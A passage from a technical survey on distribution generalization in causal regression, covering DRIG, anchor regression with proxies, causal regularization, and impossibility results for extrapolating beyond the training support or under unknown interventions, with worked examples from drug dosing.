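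Shen and colleagues use such changes in variance in a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), published in 2026. Let R₀(b) be the risk in the reference environment, R_e(b) the risk in training environment e, and ω_e weights that add up to 1. DRIG minimizes

R₀(b) + γ Σ ω_e (R_e(b) − R₀(b)).

DRIG is least squares in the reference environment at γ = 0 and least squares on the pooled data at γ = 1. With equal weights in the two-drug example, it protects against shifts in the dose of drug 1 with second moment up to 2γ. At γ = 4.5 it gives the coefficients (1.05, 1) again.

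To state the general guarantee, let v be everything that enters the equations for X and Y from outside, noise and shift together, and let V_e be the matrix E[vvᵀ] in environment e. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG is worst-case optimal over all test environments with

E[vvᵀ] ≼ V₀ + γ Σ ω_e (V_e − V₀).

As in the proof for anchor regression, the residual is a linear function of v. The risk of any b is therefore wᵀE[vvᵀ]w for some vector w, and replacing E[vvᵀ] by its bound gives the DRIG objective. The shifts do not have to be additive or independent of the noise, so an intervention may double the noise in an input. It may also act on Y or hidden variables.

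If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective. If variances change too, DRIG multiplies the changes in both means and variances by γ, whereas anchor regression multiplies only the changes in means. Shen and colleagues illustrate the difference with one input and a causal slope of 2. The input and outcome noise each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. A second environment adds a shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so the mean contributes 0.25 to the shift's second moment of 1.25. The table gives the resulting predictors when the environments are weighted equally.

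| Predictor | Largest second moment of the shift it is optimal for | Slope | Risk under a shift of second moment 3.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference environment | 0 | 2.50 | 1.53 |
| Least squares, pooled data | 0.625 | 2.31 | 1.08 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.125 | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 3.125 | 2.12 | 0.94 |
| Causal slope | no limit | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing the two methods at equal γ somewhat overstates DRIG's advantage. With a single input, anchor regression at γ = 21 gives exactly the same slope as DRIG at γ = 5. The advantage is more fundamental with several inputs, because anchor regression cannot extend protection in a direction where only the variance changed, however large γ is. If two environments differ in the variance of every input, DRIG can protect in all input directions at once.

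When Y also shifts, the DRIG slope need not approach the causal slope as γ grows. In another example from the same paper, the second environment shifts both X and Y, and the two shifts are correlated. The causal slope is still 2, but the DRIG slope tends to 2.12. If the test shifts grow while keeping the same proportions as the training shifts, the risk of both slopes rises without limit, but 30% more slowly with the slope of 2.12.

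### Noisy proxies for the anchor

Training data often omit the variable Z that drives the shifts. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, give the example of smoking habits or socioeconomic status, which affect both a patient's current health and later outcomes. The data may still contain a proxy W, which equals Z plus measurement noise.

Suppose that Z has one component with variance 1, and let ρ be the share of the variance of W that comes from Z. Anchor regression with W in place of Z protects against shifts with

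E[δ²] ≤ 1 + (γ − 1)ρ,

whereas the limit would be γ if Z had been observed. At γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the limit falls from 5 to 3. Whenever γ exceeds 1 and the proxy is noisy, the protected set is strictly smaller.

An analyst who knew ρ could compensate by raising γ to 9. But Oberst and colleagues show that the distribution of X, Y and W does not determine ρ in general, and that models with the same training distribution can have different optimal predictors. Identification fails even though the test shifts stay within the training span, because the limit on the shifts is a multiple of the variance of Z, and the data do not determine that variance in terms of observed quantities. With several anchors, even knowing the measurement noise may not be enough, because the noise can shrink the protected set more in some directions than in others, and a single γ cannot restore its shape.

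Two proxies W and W′ solve the problem if their measurement errors are independent of each other and of everything else. In place of the part of the squared error that Z explains, Oberst and colleagues use

E[W(Y − bᵀX)] E[W′(Y − bᵀX)] / E[WW′].

The measurement errors drop out of all three expectations, so replacing both proxies with Z leaves this term unchanged. Adding γ − 1 times the term to the ordinary risk gives the original anchor regression objective and its full protected set.

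With several anchors, each proxy has to respond to every direction in which Z varies. If W measures only the first component of Z and W′ only the second, together they amount to one noisy two-dimensional proxy. If neither responds to some component, the method protects against shifts in that component no better than least squares.

Oberst and colleagues also let the user specify an expected mean and covariance for Z in the test environment. This "targeted" version can move the protected set away from the training mean or stretch it in some directions, which helps if, for instance, a hospital knows its patients are poorer than average. It still protects only against changes in Z.

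### Causal regularization

DRIG in its basic form needs a reference environment with the smallest second moments, but causal regularization, the method of Berarducci and colleagues, does not. It minimizes the average risk in two environments plus γ/2 times the penalty (b − β)ᵀ|D|(b − β), where D is the difference between the two environments' second moments of the inputs.

The protected set contains every distribution of (X, Y) whose second-moment matrix is at most the training average plus γ/2 times a matrix built from |D| and β. The largest risk over this set equals the method's objective for every b. Setting γ = 0 gives least squares on the pooled data. If one environment has smaller second moments than the other in every direction, so that D has no negative eigenvalues, the method gives the same predictor as DRIG with equal weights and γ + 1 in place of γ.

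Causal regularization adds something new when each environment varies more than the other in some direction. In one simulation, the first input causes Y and Y causes the second input, so the causal coefficients are 1 and 0. One environment shifts only the first input and the other shifts only the second. As γ grows, the coefficients from causal regularization approach the causal ones. Anchor regression with the environment label as its anchor converges to different coefficients, because the label only requires the average residuals to be equal in the two environments, and this single condition doesn't determine two coefficients.

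Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, minimising the penalty on held-out data. In this simulation and a similar one, this selected 30, the largest value they tried. With unlimited data, the penalty at the chosen coefficients never rises as γ increases, so only sampling error can lead to a smaller choice. The criterion therefore reflects how precisely the data determine β, and the user still has to judge how strong the test shifts will be.

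The penalty is zero along any direction that D maps to zero, so a larger γ adds no protection there. Berarducci and colleagues note that such directions arise naturally when interventions affect only some of the inputs.

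## Nonlinear models: no guarantee beyond the support of the training inputs

Anchor regression and its extensions can protect against shifts much larger than those in training because the causal function is linear. If an extra unit of a drug lowers the marker of illness by half a unit at low doses, it does the same at high doses. If the causal function f can take any shape, its values at low doses give no information about its values at high doses. Any guarantee then depends on the region in which the test inputs fall as well as on the directions in which they have shifted.

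### From directions to regions

Gnecco and colleagues define the support of the training inputs as the set of points x for which every neighbourhood of x has positive probability. Training inputs can vary in every direction and still have a very small support. Suppose hospitals change the doses of two drugs one at a time, so that every patient receives the average dose of at least one of them. Measured as deviations from the average, the doses lie on the two coordinate axes. In a linear model without confounding, such data would determine both coefficients. But the functions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 5x₁x₂ agree everywhere on the axes and equal 2 and 7 at the point (1, 1), so the training data cannot determine how the drugs interact.

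*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies this setting, with training inputs on the axes and test inputs anywhere in the surrounding box. It uses a model of a special form. Without some such restriction, the data do not determine the interaction. The same problem arises if doctors always give the two drugs in a fixed ratio, because the training inputs then lie on a single line. *Position* (2026) covers the general case, in which the inputs fill only a lower-dimensional surface. If the function class allows smooth local changes, as large neural networks do in practice, the data do not identify f off that surface.

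Hidden confounding remains a problem even when test inputs stay inside the support. In the earlier example of the causal and confounded worlds, Gaussian doses cover the whole plane, so no shift can move the inputs outside the support. Yet the training data do not determine the best predictor when the dosing of drug 2 changes. Christiansen and colleagues therefore assume that f is identified on the support, then work out what else generalization requires.

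### Types of intervention

Their model is

X = μ(Z) + η,  Y = f(X) + ξ,

where Z is an exogenous variable, which may be absent, and a hidden variable H can affect both noise terms. Both have mean zero and are independent of Z. An intervention on X leaves f and the distribution of ξ alone. (Interventions on Z raise a further problem, because their effect on X may be unknown.) Christiansen and colleagues use four terms:

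- A set of interventions is support-reducing if all the inputs it can produce lie in the training support.
- It is support-extending if some of them lie outside.
- An intervention is confounding-removing if it makes X independent of H, as when a hospital randomizes its doses.
- An intervention is confounding-preserving if it computes the new X from Z, μ(Z), η and fresh independent noise. H then affects X only through η, as it did in training. Adding a random amount to each dose is an example.

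An intervention that gives everyone the same fixed dose is both confounding-removing and confounding-preserving. Others are neither, and these can prevent generalization even when f is known. Suppose that in training

X = Z + N₁ + H/k,  Y = βX + N₂ + H/k,

where H is the severity of the illness, k is its standard deviation, and Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent of H and of one another, with mean zero and variance 1. The term H/k has variance 1 for every k. If H/k has the same distribution for every k, so do the training data. Since Z is a valid instrument, the data identify β. Now a hospital adopts a protocol that sets each dose equal to severity, X = H. Then Y = (β + 1/k)X + N₂, and the best slope is β + 1/k. But nobody recorded severity, so the data do not determine its scale k.

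The slope β has a risk of 2 under this protocol, compared with 1 for the best slope. Any other fixed slope b has a risk of ((β − b)k + 1)² + 1, which grows without limit as k increases. So no single slope is close to optimal in all the equivalent models.

To exclude such cases, Christiansen and colleagues require a set of interventions to be "well-behaved", meaning that either all of them are confounding-preserving or at least one is confounding-removing.

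### What the training data determine inside the support

They prove that generalization is possible if the interventions on X are well-behaved and support-reducing and f is identified on the training support (Proposition 4.3). A single predictor is then optimal, or as close to optimal as desired, in every observationally equivalent model.

The proof is short when one of the interventions is confounding-removing, because the causal function is then worst-case optimal, as the background section explained. Equivalent models may have different causal functions outside the training support, but these functions agree inside it. Every test input lies inside the support, so the same function is optimal for all the models.

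If every intervention is confounding-preserving, we can work out the test distributions. We know f on the support, so we can compute ξ = Y − f(X) for each training observation. The mean of X given Z is μ(Z), and subtracting it from X gives η. We therefore know the joint distribution of Z, η and ξ. The intervention builds the new inputs from Z, η and noise with a known distribution. These inputs stay inside the support, so we know f at each of them, and adding ξ gives the new outcomes. The resulting test distributions determine the robust risk of every predictor.

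In this second case, the best predictor usually differs from f, because X still carries information about ξ. In the one-drug hospital, for example, if we knew f, we could compute the covariance between ξ and the dose, which is the other unknown in the formula for the worst-case optimal slope.

Assuming that f is identified is demanding, and the assumption fails in that hospital if we have only its records of doses and outcomes. We can identify f if we have a suitable instrument or if there is no confounding. We need to know f at every point of the support, even points with probability zero, because an intervention may set the dose to such a value. If f is continuous, knowing it with probability one is enough, since two continuous functions that agree with probability one agree on the whole support.

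Gnecco and colleagues do not need to identify f, but they still need a condition on where the test inputs fall. They assume either that every event with probability zero in training also has probability zero at test time, or that any two functions in the class that agree on the training inputs also agree on the test inputs. The first condition is somewhat stricter than requiring the test inputs to stay inside the training support. For example, if training doses vary continuously, it rules out giving everyone a dose of exactly 0.9 at test time.

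### Two functions that agree in training

Suppose the training inputs cover the interval [−1, 1], where f(x) = x, and there is no hidden confounding. The function could equal x everywhere, or it could equal x up to 1 and have slope 21 beyond that point. Both versions are continuous and fit the training data equally well. If a test environment sets X = 2, the first gives 2 and the second gives 1 + 21 = 22.

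| Prediction at x = 2 | Squared error if f(2) = 2 | Squared error if f(2) = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 400 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 |
| 22 | 400 | 0 |

Any prediction at x = 2 differs from 2 or from 22 by at least 10, so in one of the two models its squared error is at least 100, plus the variance of the outcome noise, which no predictor can avoid. A rival with slope 201 would raise this lower bound to 10,000. Moving the test input closer to the support helps only if something limits the slope. At x = 1.01, the original rival differs from f by only 0.2, but a rival with slope 2,001 differs by 20, as much as the original did at x = 2.

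Fitted models show the same ambiguity. In *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026), ten neural networks with different random starting weights learned from the same noise-free data. They agreed in the training region but tended to disagree outside it, regardless of the training region's size. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes three small networks with different activation functions, the nonlinear functions their units apply. All three fitted x² almost exactly on [−3, 3] but departed from it immediately outside that interval. How they departed depended on the activation function, not on the shape of x².

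*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial as an example. On [−π, π] they differ by less than 0.007, so a little noise would hide the difference. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

An estimator that deals properly with confounding has the same problem. Christiansen and colleagues applied a nonparametric instrumental-variable method to simulated data sets of 200 observations each. The method recovered the causal function well within the training range, but its estimates were unreliable outside it.

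### The impossibility theorem

Proposition 4.7 extends the example to any number of inputs and allows hidden confounding. Suppose f may be any continuous function, and a well-behaved set of interventions on X can produce inputs throughout some open region outside the training support. Then for every continuous predictor g and every c > 0, there is an observationally equivalent model in which the robust risk of g exceeds the smallest possible robust risk by at least c. This holds even if f is identified on the support.

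To prove it, we choose an intervention that, with probability p > 0, places the inputs in a small ball B separated from the training support by a gap. We then replace f with a continuous function f̃ that equals f on the training support and g + t on B, where t > 0, and keep the rest of the model the same. The gap leaves room to join the two parts continuously.

The new model has the same training distribution, because f̃ and f differ only where no training inputs fall. The intervention does not involve f, so it still places the inputs in B with probability p. On B, the error of g is Y − g(X) = t + ξ. Let 1_B equal 1 when X is in B and 0 otherwise, and let σ² be the variance of ξ. Counting only the errors on B, the risk of g is at least

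E[(t + ξ)² 1_B] ≥ t²p − 2tσ√p.

This inequality drops the non-negative term E[ξ² 1_B] and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which E[ξ 1_B] is at least −σ√p. In the new model, the causal function f̃ has risk σ² in every environment, so the smallest robust risk is at most σ². The excess robust risk of g is therefore at least

t²p − 2tσ√p − σ².

This reaches c when t = (σ + √(2σ² + c))/√p. For example, with σ = 1 and p = 0.01, t = 111 gives an excess of 100.

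The argument also applies to a single test point outside the support, such as x = 2 in the example. Because the support is closed, some ball around that point contains no point of the support.

As in the linear case, a larger sample from the same training distribution does not help. *Position* proves that when two equivalent models give different answers to a question, any estimator has at least a 50% chance of answering wrongly in one of them, whatever the sample size. Only an assumption about how f continues outside the support, such as a limit on its slope, can rule out the troublesome models.

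### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) had already found similar limits for classification in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their learner receives examples labelled 0 or 1 from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target distribution. It succeeds if, with high probability, its error on the target is close to that of the best classifier in a fixed class. The paper's examples use threshold classifiers, which label everything below a cut-off 1 and everything else 0.

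They examined three common assumptions:

- Covariate shift: the probability of each label given the input is the same in the source and the target.
- Similar inputs: the source and the target give nearly the same probability to every region on which two classifiers in the class can disagree. For threshold classifiers, these regions are intervals.
- A good joint classifier: some classifier in the class has low error on both distributions.

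An earlier theorem guarantees that a learner can succeed by training on the source examples alone if the source and target inputs are similar and a single classifier does well on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues prove that success is no longer guaranteed if either condition is replaced by the assumption of covariate shift.

Similar input distributions and covariate shift are not enough to guarantee low error on the target. Suppose 2,000 evenly spaced points lie on a line, numbered in order. The source distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0, and the target is uniform over the even-numbered points. The probabilities that the two distributions assign to any interval differ by at most 0.001. The even-numbered points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and both cases satisfy covariate shift because the distributions have no points in common.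 The learner receives the same data in both cases, and any classifier's target error rates in the two cases add up to 1. So for every learner and every sample size, in at least one of the two cases the learner has at least a 50% chance of misclassifying half the target or more.

When source and target inputs differ, the problem remains even if one classifier does well on both. Suppose the source inputs are spread over [0, 1] and the target inputs lie only in [1 − ε, 1], where they alternate with source points as before. The source labels are 0 between 1 − 3ε and 1 − ε, and 1 elsewhere. If the target labels are 1, the classifier that always predicts 1 has a total source and target error of 2ε. If the target labels are 0, the classifier that predicts 1 below 1 − 3ε and 0 above it has a total error of ε. A good joint classifier exists in both cases, but the learner cannot tell which one it is.

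Like the proof of Proposition 4.7, these proofs keep the observed data fixed and change the labels where no labelled example can fall. They also show that unlabelled test inputs do not remove the ambiguity. The same is true in regression, because the inputs have the same distribution under f and f̃ even after the intervention. However, the error rate in classification cannot exceed 1, whereas squared error in regression has no upper limit.

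Hidden confounding can violate the covariate shift assumption. Another pair of examples from Ben-David and colleagues shows that, without this assumption, prediction can fail even inside the support. The source inputs are uniform over [0, 1], with the same labels as above, and the target inputs are uniform over [1 − ε, 1]. Reweighting, a popular method, gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. Here it uses only the examples in [1 − ε, 1] and learns to predict 1. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 1 − 3ε and therefore predicts 0 for the whole target. Reweighting is always right and ordinary training always wrong if the target labels are 1, as covariate shift implies, but the reverse is true if they are 0. Proposition 4.3 avoids this problem by restricting how the intervention may affect the confounding.

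Proposition 4.3 also differs in treating any region with positive probability as observed, even though a finite sample may miss it. Ben-David and colleagues point out that their examples would still work if the source gave a tiny probability to every target point, which would make the supports coincide. For example, if the even-numbered points had a total source probability of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 labelled examples would have a 99.9% chance of containing none of them, although an infinite sample would reveal all their labels.

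Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, later showed that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs increases, even under very strong assumptions about the source and the target. In some settings, most of these samples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often easier to obtain. Christiansen and colleagues similarly note that in regression a finite data set always lies in a bounded region, so in practice one needs assumptions about f outside that region even when the true support is the whole line.

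### Why distance from the training distribution is a poor guide

The odd- and even-numbered points show that two distributions can be close by one common measure but share no support. In the one-input regression example, a test distribution can similarly be close to the training distribution but extend beyond its support. Suppose a new hospital draws 99% of its doses from the training distribution and sets the remaining 1% to x = 2. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Between the training and hospital distributions, it is only 0.01, whichever function is true. But any predictor has an excess risk of at least 0.01 × 100 = 1 under f, the rival with slope 21, or both. If the rival has slope 2,001, this minimum rises to 10,000.

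Now suppose a hospital gives every patient a dose of exactly 0.9. The total variation distance from the training distribution is 1, the largest possible value, because a continuous training distribution gives this exact dose probability zero. Yet the training data determine that f(0.9) = 0.9, which is the best prediction. If training doses are Gaussian and the data identify f on the whole line, a hospital could also add 1,000 units to every dose without leaving the support. Christiansen and colleagues point out that with a function class that extrapolates, generalization is possible even to test distributions arbitrarily far from training by any reasonable measure.

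A distance between the training and test distributions measures how much probability has moved and, for some distances, how far, but identification depends on whether the training data determine f where that probability ends up. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an error bound for domain adaptation that uses the lack of overlap between the supports instead of a distance.

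Many methods for robust prediction protect against all test distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution is infinite if the test distribution puts probability outside the training support, so limiting it excludes such shifts. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, allows the support to change. Limiting this distance for X and Y together also limits how far the outcomes can move. In the hospital that gives 1% of patients a dose of 2, the rival with slope 2,001 moves the average outcome by about 20, so a Wasserstein limit of 1 would exclude it. Choosing the limit therefore involves an assumption about f outside the support.

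Another option is to enlarge the support, which is how Christiansen and colleagues interpret data augmentation. In image classification, data augmentation means adding rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images. The copies keep the original labels, so the method relies on knowing that the changes do not affect the correct label.

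## When the effect of an intervention on the inputs is unknown

Even if the data identify the causal function f everywhere, they may not determine the best predictor. Under hidden confounding, the inputs also carry information about the outcome noise ξ, and how much depends on how the intervention changes them. In the linear analysis, the user described the test shift through the matrix M, but often a user knows only the cause of the shift. For example, the user may know that a hospital will adopt a new dosing guideline but not how doses will respond. Christiansen and colleagues prove that not knowing how the intervention changes the inputs can make generalization impossible, even if f is linear and the data identify it.

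### Setting an exogenous variable to a new value

Suppose the only input is a dose X, measured as a deviation from a standard dose, with X = μ(Z) + η and Y = βX + ξ. Let η and ξ have variances 1 and 2, respectively, and covariance 1. Z is a guideline setting that hospitals choose for reasons unrelated to their patients. In training, Z ranges from −1 to 1 and the average dose equals the setting, so μ(z) = z. Z is then a valid instrument, and the data identify β and the joint distribution of η and ξ.

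A new hospital now chooses Z = 2. Its doctors might ignore such an extreme setting and go back to the standard dose, so that μ(2) = 0, or they might overreact, so that μ(2) = 3. A continuous function can do either after passing through μ(1) = 1, and the training records are the same in both cases. Writing μ for μ(2), the risk of a slope b in the new hospital is

(b − β)²(1 + μ²) − 2(b − β) + 2.

The best slope is therefore β + 1/(1 + μ²), which is β + 1 if μ = 0 and β + 0.1 if μ = 3.

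| Slope | Risk if μ = 0 | Risk if μ = 3 | Risk if μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β + 1 | 1 | 10 | 10,001 |
| β + 0.1 | 1.81 | 1.9 | 101.81 |
| β | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only the causal slope β has a risk that does not depend on μ. For any other slope, the risk grows without bound as μ grows. Yet β is never the best slope for a given μ. Raising the slope from β by d > 0 changes the risk by d²(1 + μ²) − 2d, which is negative when d is less than 2/(1 + μ²). The range of slopes that do better than β shrinks towards zero as μ grows, and the training data put no limit on μ. Distribution generalization therefore fails, because β has a risk 1 above the minimum when μ = 0, and the gap for every other slope grows without bound as μ grows.

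Proposition 4.9 states this for any number of inputs. It assumes that f is linear, that μ can be any continuous function, and that η and ξ are correlated. It also assumes that the interventions can fix Z at any value in a bounded set that contains an open region outside the training support. Generalization is then impossible. For every linear predictor other than f and every c > 0, there is an equivalent model in which the predictor's robust risk exceeds the minimum by at least c.

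In the first part of the proof, we take a predictor with the wrong coefficient on some input j. We leave μ unchanged on the training support and let its jth coordinate rise to n at one unseen value of Z. The risk at that value then includes n² times the squared error in the coefficient, so it grows without bound as n increases. In the second part, we start from the causal coefficients and move a small distance in the direction of the covariance vector E[ηξ]. The risk initially falls at the same rate, 2‖E[ηξ]‖, at every value of Z. Since μ is bounded on the set of allowed values, one sufficiently small step lowers the risk at all of them.

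This result requires confounding. If η and ξ were uncorrelated, β would be the best slope for every μ, so not knowing μ would not matter. By contrast, not knowing f outside the training support is a problem even without confounding.

These predictors are lines through the origin, but allowing an intercept does not help. If we knew μ, we could predict βX + (X − μ), using the difference between a patient's dose and the hospital's average dose as a sign of severity. The risk would be 1 for every μ. Without knowing μ, we cannot set the intercept, and any line with a slope other than β still has unlimited risk. When intercepts are allowed, the risk of the causal slope is 1 above the optimum for every μ, not only for μ = 0.

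To find the best predictor, we also need the value of μ at the new setting. Christiansen and colleagues show that if the data determine μ at every value of Z that can occur in training or testing, one can rewrite interventions on Z as confounding-preserving interventions on X, so the earlier positive results apply. Since μ(z) is the average of X at Z = z, the training data determine μ within the range of Z they cover if μ is continuous. Outside that range, we need an assumption about the shape of μ. For example, if μ is linear, then μ(2) = 2 and the best slope through the origin is β + 0.2.

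In *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023) use the same linearity to predict the average outcome at unseen values of Z when f is nonlinear. They prove that regressing Y on Z is not enough. Suppose that X = Z + η with standard Gaussian η, and that Z is −1 or 1 in training. The functions f(x) = x² and f(x) = 2 both give an average outcome of 2 at each training value, but at Z = 2 the averages are 5 and 2. An analyst who also records X can tell these functions apart, because η spreads the inputs over the whole line.

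### A hospital that is not on the list

If Z is the name of a hospital, continuity has no meaning. The function μ is a list of average inputs, one per hospital, and the averages for the training hospitals do not constrain the average for a new one. Christiansen and colleagues note that a similar impossibility result holds when Z is categorical, because an unseen category can move the inputs outside their training support.

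Gnecco and colleagues fit a categorical Z into the linear model by encoding each category as a vector, so that X equals a fixed matrix times Z plus noise. This works if the input distributions in the different categories are shifted copies of one another. But the encoding gives no vector for a new hospital. To apply the theory, one has to assume that the new hospital's average inputs differ from those of the training hospitals only in directions in which the training hospitals' averages already differ from one another. This is the same condition on the training span S as before.

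Londschien and colleagues rely on this assumption when they use the intensive care database as the anchor. They expected three of the nine databases, including the one from the children's hospital, to differ most from the rest, and left these three out of training in most of their experiments. But we cannot infer, just from knowing that a database comes from a children's hospital, whether it differs from adult units in the same directions as adult units differ from one another.

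Research on gene knockouts runs into the same difficulty. Biologists can switch off many genes one at a time, but they cannot test every combination. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) assume that each knockout adds a fixed vector to a hidden state of the cell, and that an unknown nonlinear function turns this state into the measurements. A label records which genes are off. They prove that the data determine the distribution of measurements under a new knockout if its label, relative to a reference condition, is a linear combination of the training labels. The result also requires further conditions, including a Gaussian hidden state and sufficiently varied training knockouts.

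Data on untreated cells and on the knockouts of genes 1 and 2 are therefore enough to predict what happens when both genes are off, but not what happens when gene 3 is off. In an example by von Kügelgen and colleagues, knocking out gene 1 shifts the hidden state by (1, 0), gene 2 by (0, 1) and gene 3 by (1, 1). The shift from gene 3 is the sum of the other two, so it lies in a direction that training has covered. But nothing in the training data connects the label "gene 3" with that shift, so the effect of knocking out gene 3 remains undetermined.

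To make such a connection, they suggest describing each gene by features from the literature or from pretrained models, and assuming that the shift is linear in those features. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists other structures that researchers have used to predict the effects of unseen interventions, such as additive effects of hidden factors and low-rank or sparse patterns across combinations.

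### Changing how the hidden variable enters the inputs

The previous section described a protocol that sets each dose equal to the severity of the illness, H, whose standard deviation k is unknown. Proposition 4.2 extends this to protocols of the form X = iH, where the strength i ranges over a bounded closed set of positive numbers. The training equations are still X = Z + N₁ + H/k and Y = βX + N₂ + H/k, where all the terms other than βX have variance 1. Under the protocol, H/k equals X/(ik), so the best slope is β + 1/(ik), which depends on k even though the distribution of the training data does not.

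Suppose i can be anywhere between 1 and 3. A slope β + d has risk (1 − dik)² + 1, and d = 1/(2k) minimizes the largest of these risks. The resulting robust risk is 1.25 for every k, compared with 2 for the causal slope β, so β's robust risk is 0.75 above the optimum in every equivalent model. Any other fixed slope does much worse in some of these models. For instance, β + 0.5 is optimal if k = 1 but has a robust risk of 842 if k = 20.

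The problem arises because the protocol is defined in units of severity, while the training data show only the variation in doses and outcomes that severity caused. Suppose a hospital instead uses a confounding-preserving intervention that doubles all the variation in dose between patients at the same value of Z, so that X = Z + 2η. The variance of X becomes 9 and its covariance with ξ becomes 2, so the best slope is β + 2/9 for every k.

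An intervention that doubles only the doctors' response to severity falls in between. In the model above, X would be Z + N₁ + 2H/k and the best slope would be β + 1/3. But this assumes that severity affects the dose and the marker equally strongly in training. If all the variables are Gaussian, the same training data could come from a model in which the effect on the dose is s times as strong and the effect on the marker 1/s times as strong, with the variances of N₁ and N₂ adjusted to match. This is possible for s² between 0.5 and 2. Over that range, the best slope after the intervention falls from about β + 0.44 to β + 0.22, so the data don't determine the best predictor but do restrict it to a narrow range.

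### What unlabelled test inputs reveal

Records of the new hospital's doses, without the outcomes, can resolve the ambiguity here, although they could not when f was unknown outside the support or β∗ was unknown outside the training span. After the change of guideline, the average dose in the new hospital estimates μ(2), with a standard error of 0.1 for 100 patients. Under the protocol X = iH with a fixed i, the standard deviation of the doses is ik, so the best slope is β plus the reciprocal of that standard deviation. The two impossibility results apply to an analyst who must choose a predictor before seeing any doses from the new hospital.

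The analyst still has to know what kind of intervention took place, because doses with a standard deviation of 3 could come from a protocol based on severity, where the best slope is β + 1/3, or from randomized dosing, where it is β.

### Passing an invariance test in training

Many methods for robust prediction avoid modelling the intervention. Instead, they choose the most accurate function among those whose residual Y − g(X) behaves in the same way at all training values of Z. This approach is sound for linear functions, because the residual depends on Z only through a linear term. If that term is zero across sufficiently varied training values, it is zero everywhere. Gnecco and colleagues show that this argument fails for more flexible functions.

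They call a function invariant if its residual has the same distribution in training and in every allowed test environment. Since nobody can check this on training data, existing methods use one of three substitutes:

- The residual is independent of Z.
- The residual has mean zero at every value of Z.
- The residual is uncorrelated with Z.

Each condition implies the next if the residual has mean zero overall. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, use independence, which can identify causal functions that the weaker conditions cannot. In one of their examples, Z changes the variance of X but not its mean. Correlations with Z then give no information about the slope, but independence determines it. To choose among functions that meet this condition, they put as much weight on accuracy as they can without a statistical test rejecting independence.

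If the test environments can fix Z at any value, every invariant function has residuals independent of Z. Gnecco and colleagues prove that the converse holds when every event with probability zero in training also has probability zero at test time, but can fail otherwise. In their counterexample, Z is either −1 or 1 in training, V and U are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and

X = Z + V,  Y = V + U.

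X has no effect on Y, so f = 0, and V is a hidden confounder. Let g(x) = x − 1 for x between 0 and 2, and g(x) = x + 1 for x between −2 and 0. Above 2, g stays at 1, and below −2 it stays at −1. When Z = 1, X lies between 0 and 2, so g(X) = X − 1 = V. When Z = −1, X lies between −2 and 0, so g(X) = X + 1 = V. The residual is therefore U at both training values of Z, and it is independent of Z. The risk of g is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for f.

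At Z = 3, the inputs lie between 2 and 4, where g equals 1. The residual becomes V + U − 1, and the risk of g rises to 5/3, while the risk of f stays at 2/3. The function g can also fail without extrapolation in X. At Z = 0, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, well inside their training support, but g(X) is V − 1 or V + 1 and its risk is 4/3.

No test on these training data could reject g, because the same data would arise if g were the causal function, U were the outcome noise, and there were no confounding. In that model, g would be right at every value of Z. An analyst who knew that f was linear could rule out that model, since Z is a valid instrument and identifies the slope as 0.

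A second example adds Z = 0 to the training data with probability 1/6 and gives −1 and 1 a probability of 5/12 each. Independence now fails for g, because its residual is U at −1 and 1 but U + 1 or U − 1 at 0. By symmetry, though, the residual still has mean zero at all three values. Its training risk is

(5/6)(1/3) + (1/6)(4/3) = 1/2,

compared with 2/3 for f. A method that minimizes training risk among functions with mean-zero residuals will therefore prefer g to f, although f is invariant and g is not.

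Going back to the stricter independence test does not solve the problem. Let h(x) be the fractional part of x minus 1/2 on [−2, 2], and constant on either side. Z is always a whole number in training, so h(X) = h(V), and the residual is U + 1/2 or U − 1/2 with equal probability at every training value of Z. The residual is therefore independent of Z, and the training risk of h is 7/12, again less than 2/3. But at Z = 1/2, which never occurs in training, the risk of h is 5/6. Gnecco and colleagues instead propose the boosted control function, which targets invariance over all the allowed test distributions.

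Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting, which replaces the linear predictor in anchor regression with an ensemble of decision trees and still penalizes differences in average residuals between databases. Like g, the ensemble is constant outside the training range, which they regard as a cautious way to handle shifts. They say that anchor boosting lacks the robustness guarantees of linear anchor regression, apart from a preliminary result for infinite γ.

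## How many training environments are needed when the features are hidden

So far the inputs have been quantities such as doses, and the question was which of their shifts the training data cover. When the input is an image, the relevant quantities are hidden in the pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so the network can do well in training by relying on the background, and then misclassify a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is a stable feature because its relationship with the label is the same in every environment, while the background is unstable. The network has to extract both features from the pixels before it can keep the shape and discard the background.

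### Invariant risk minimization

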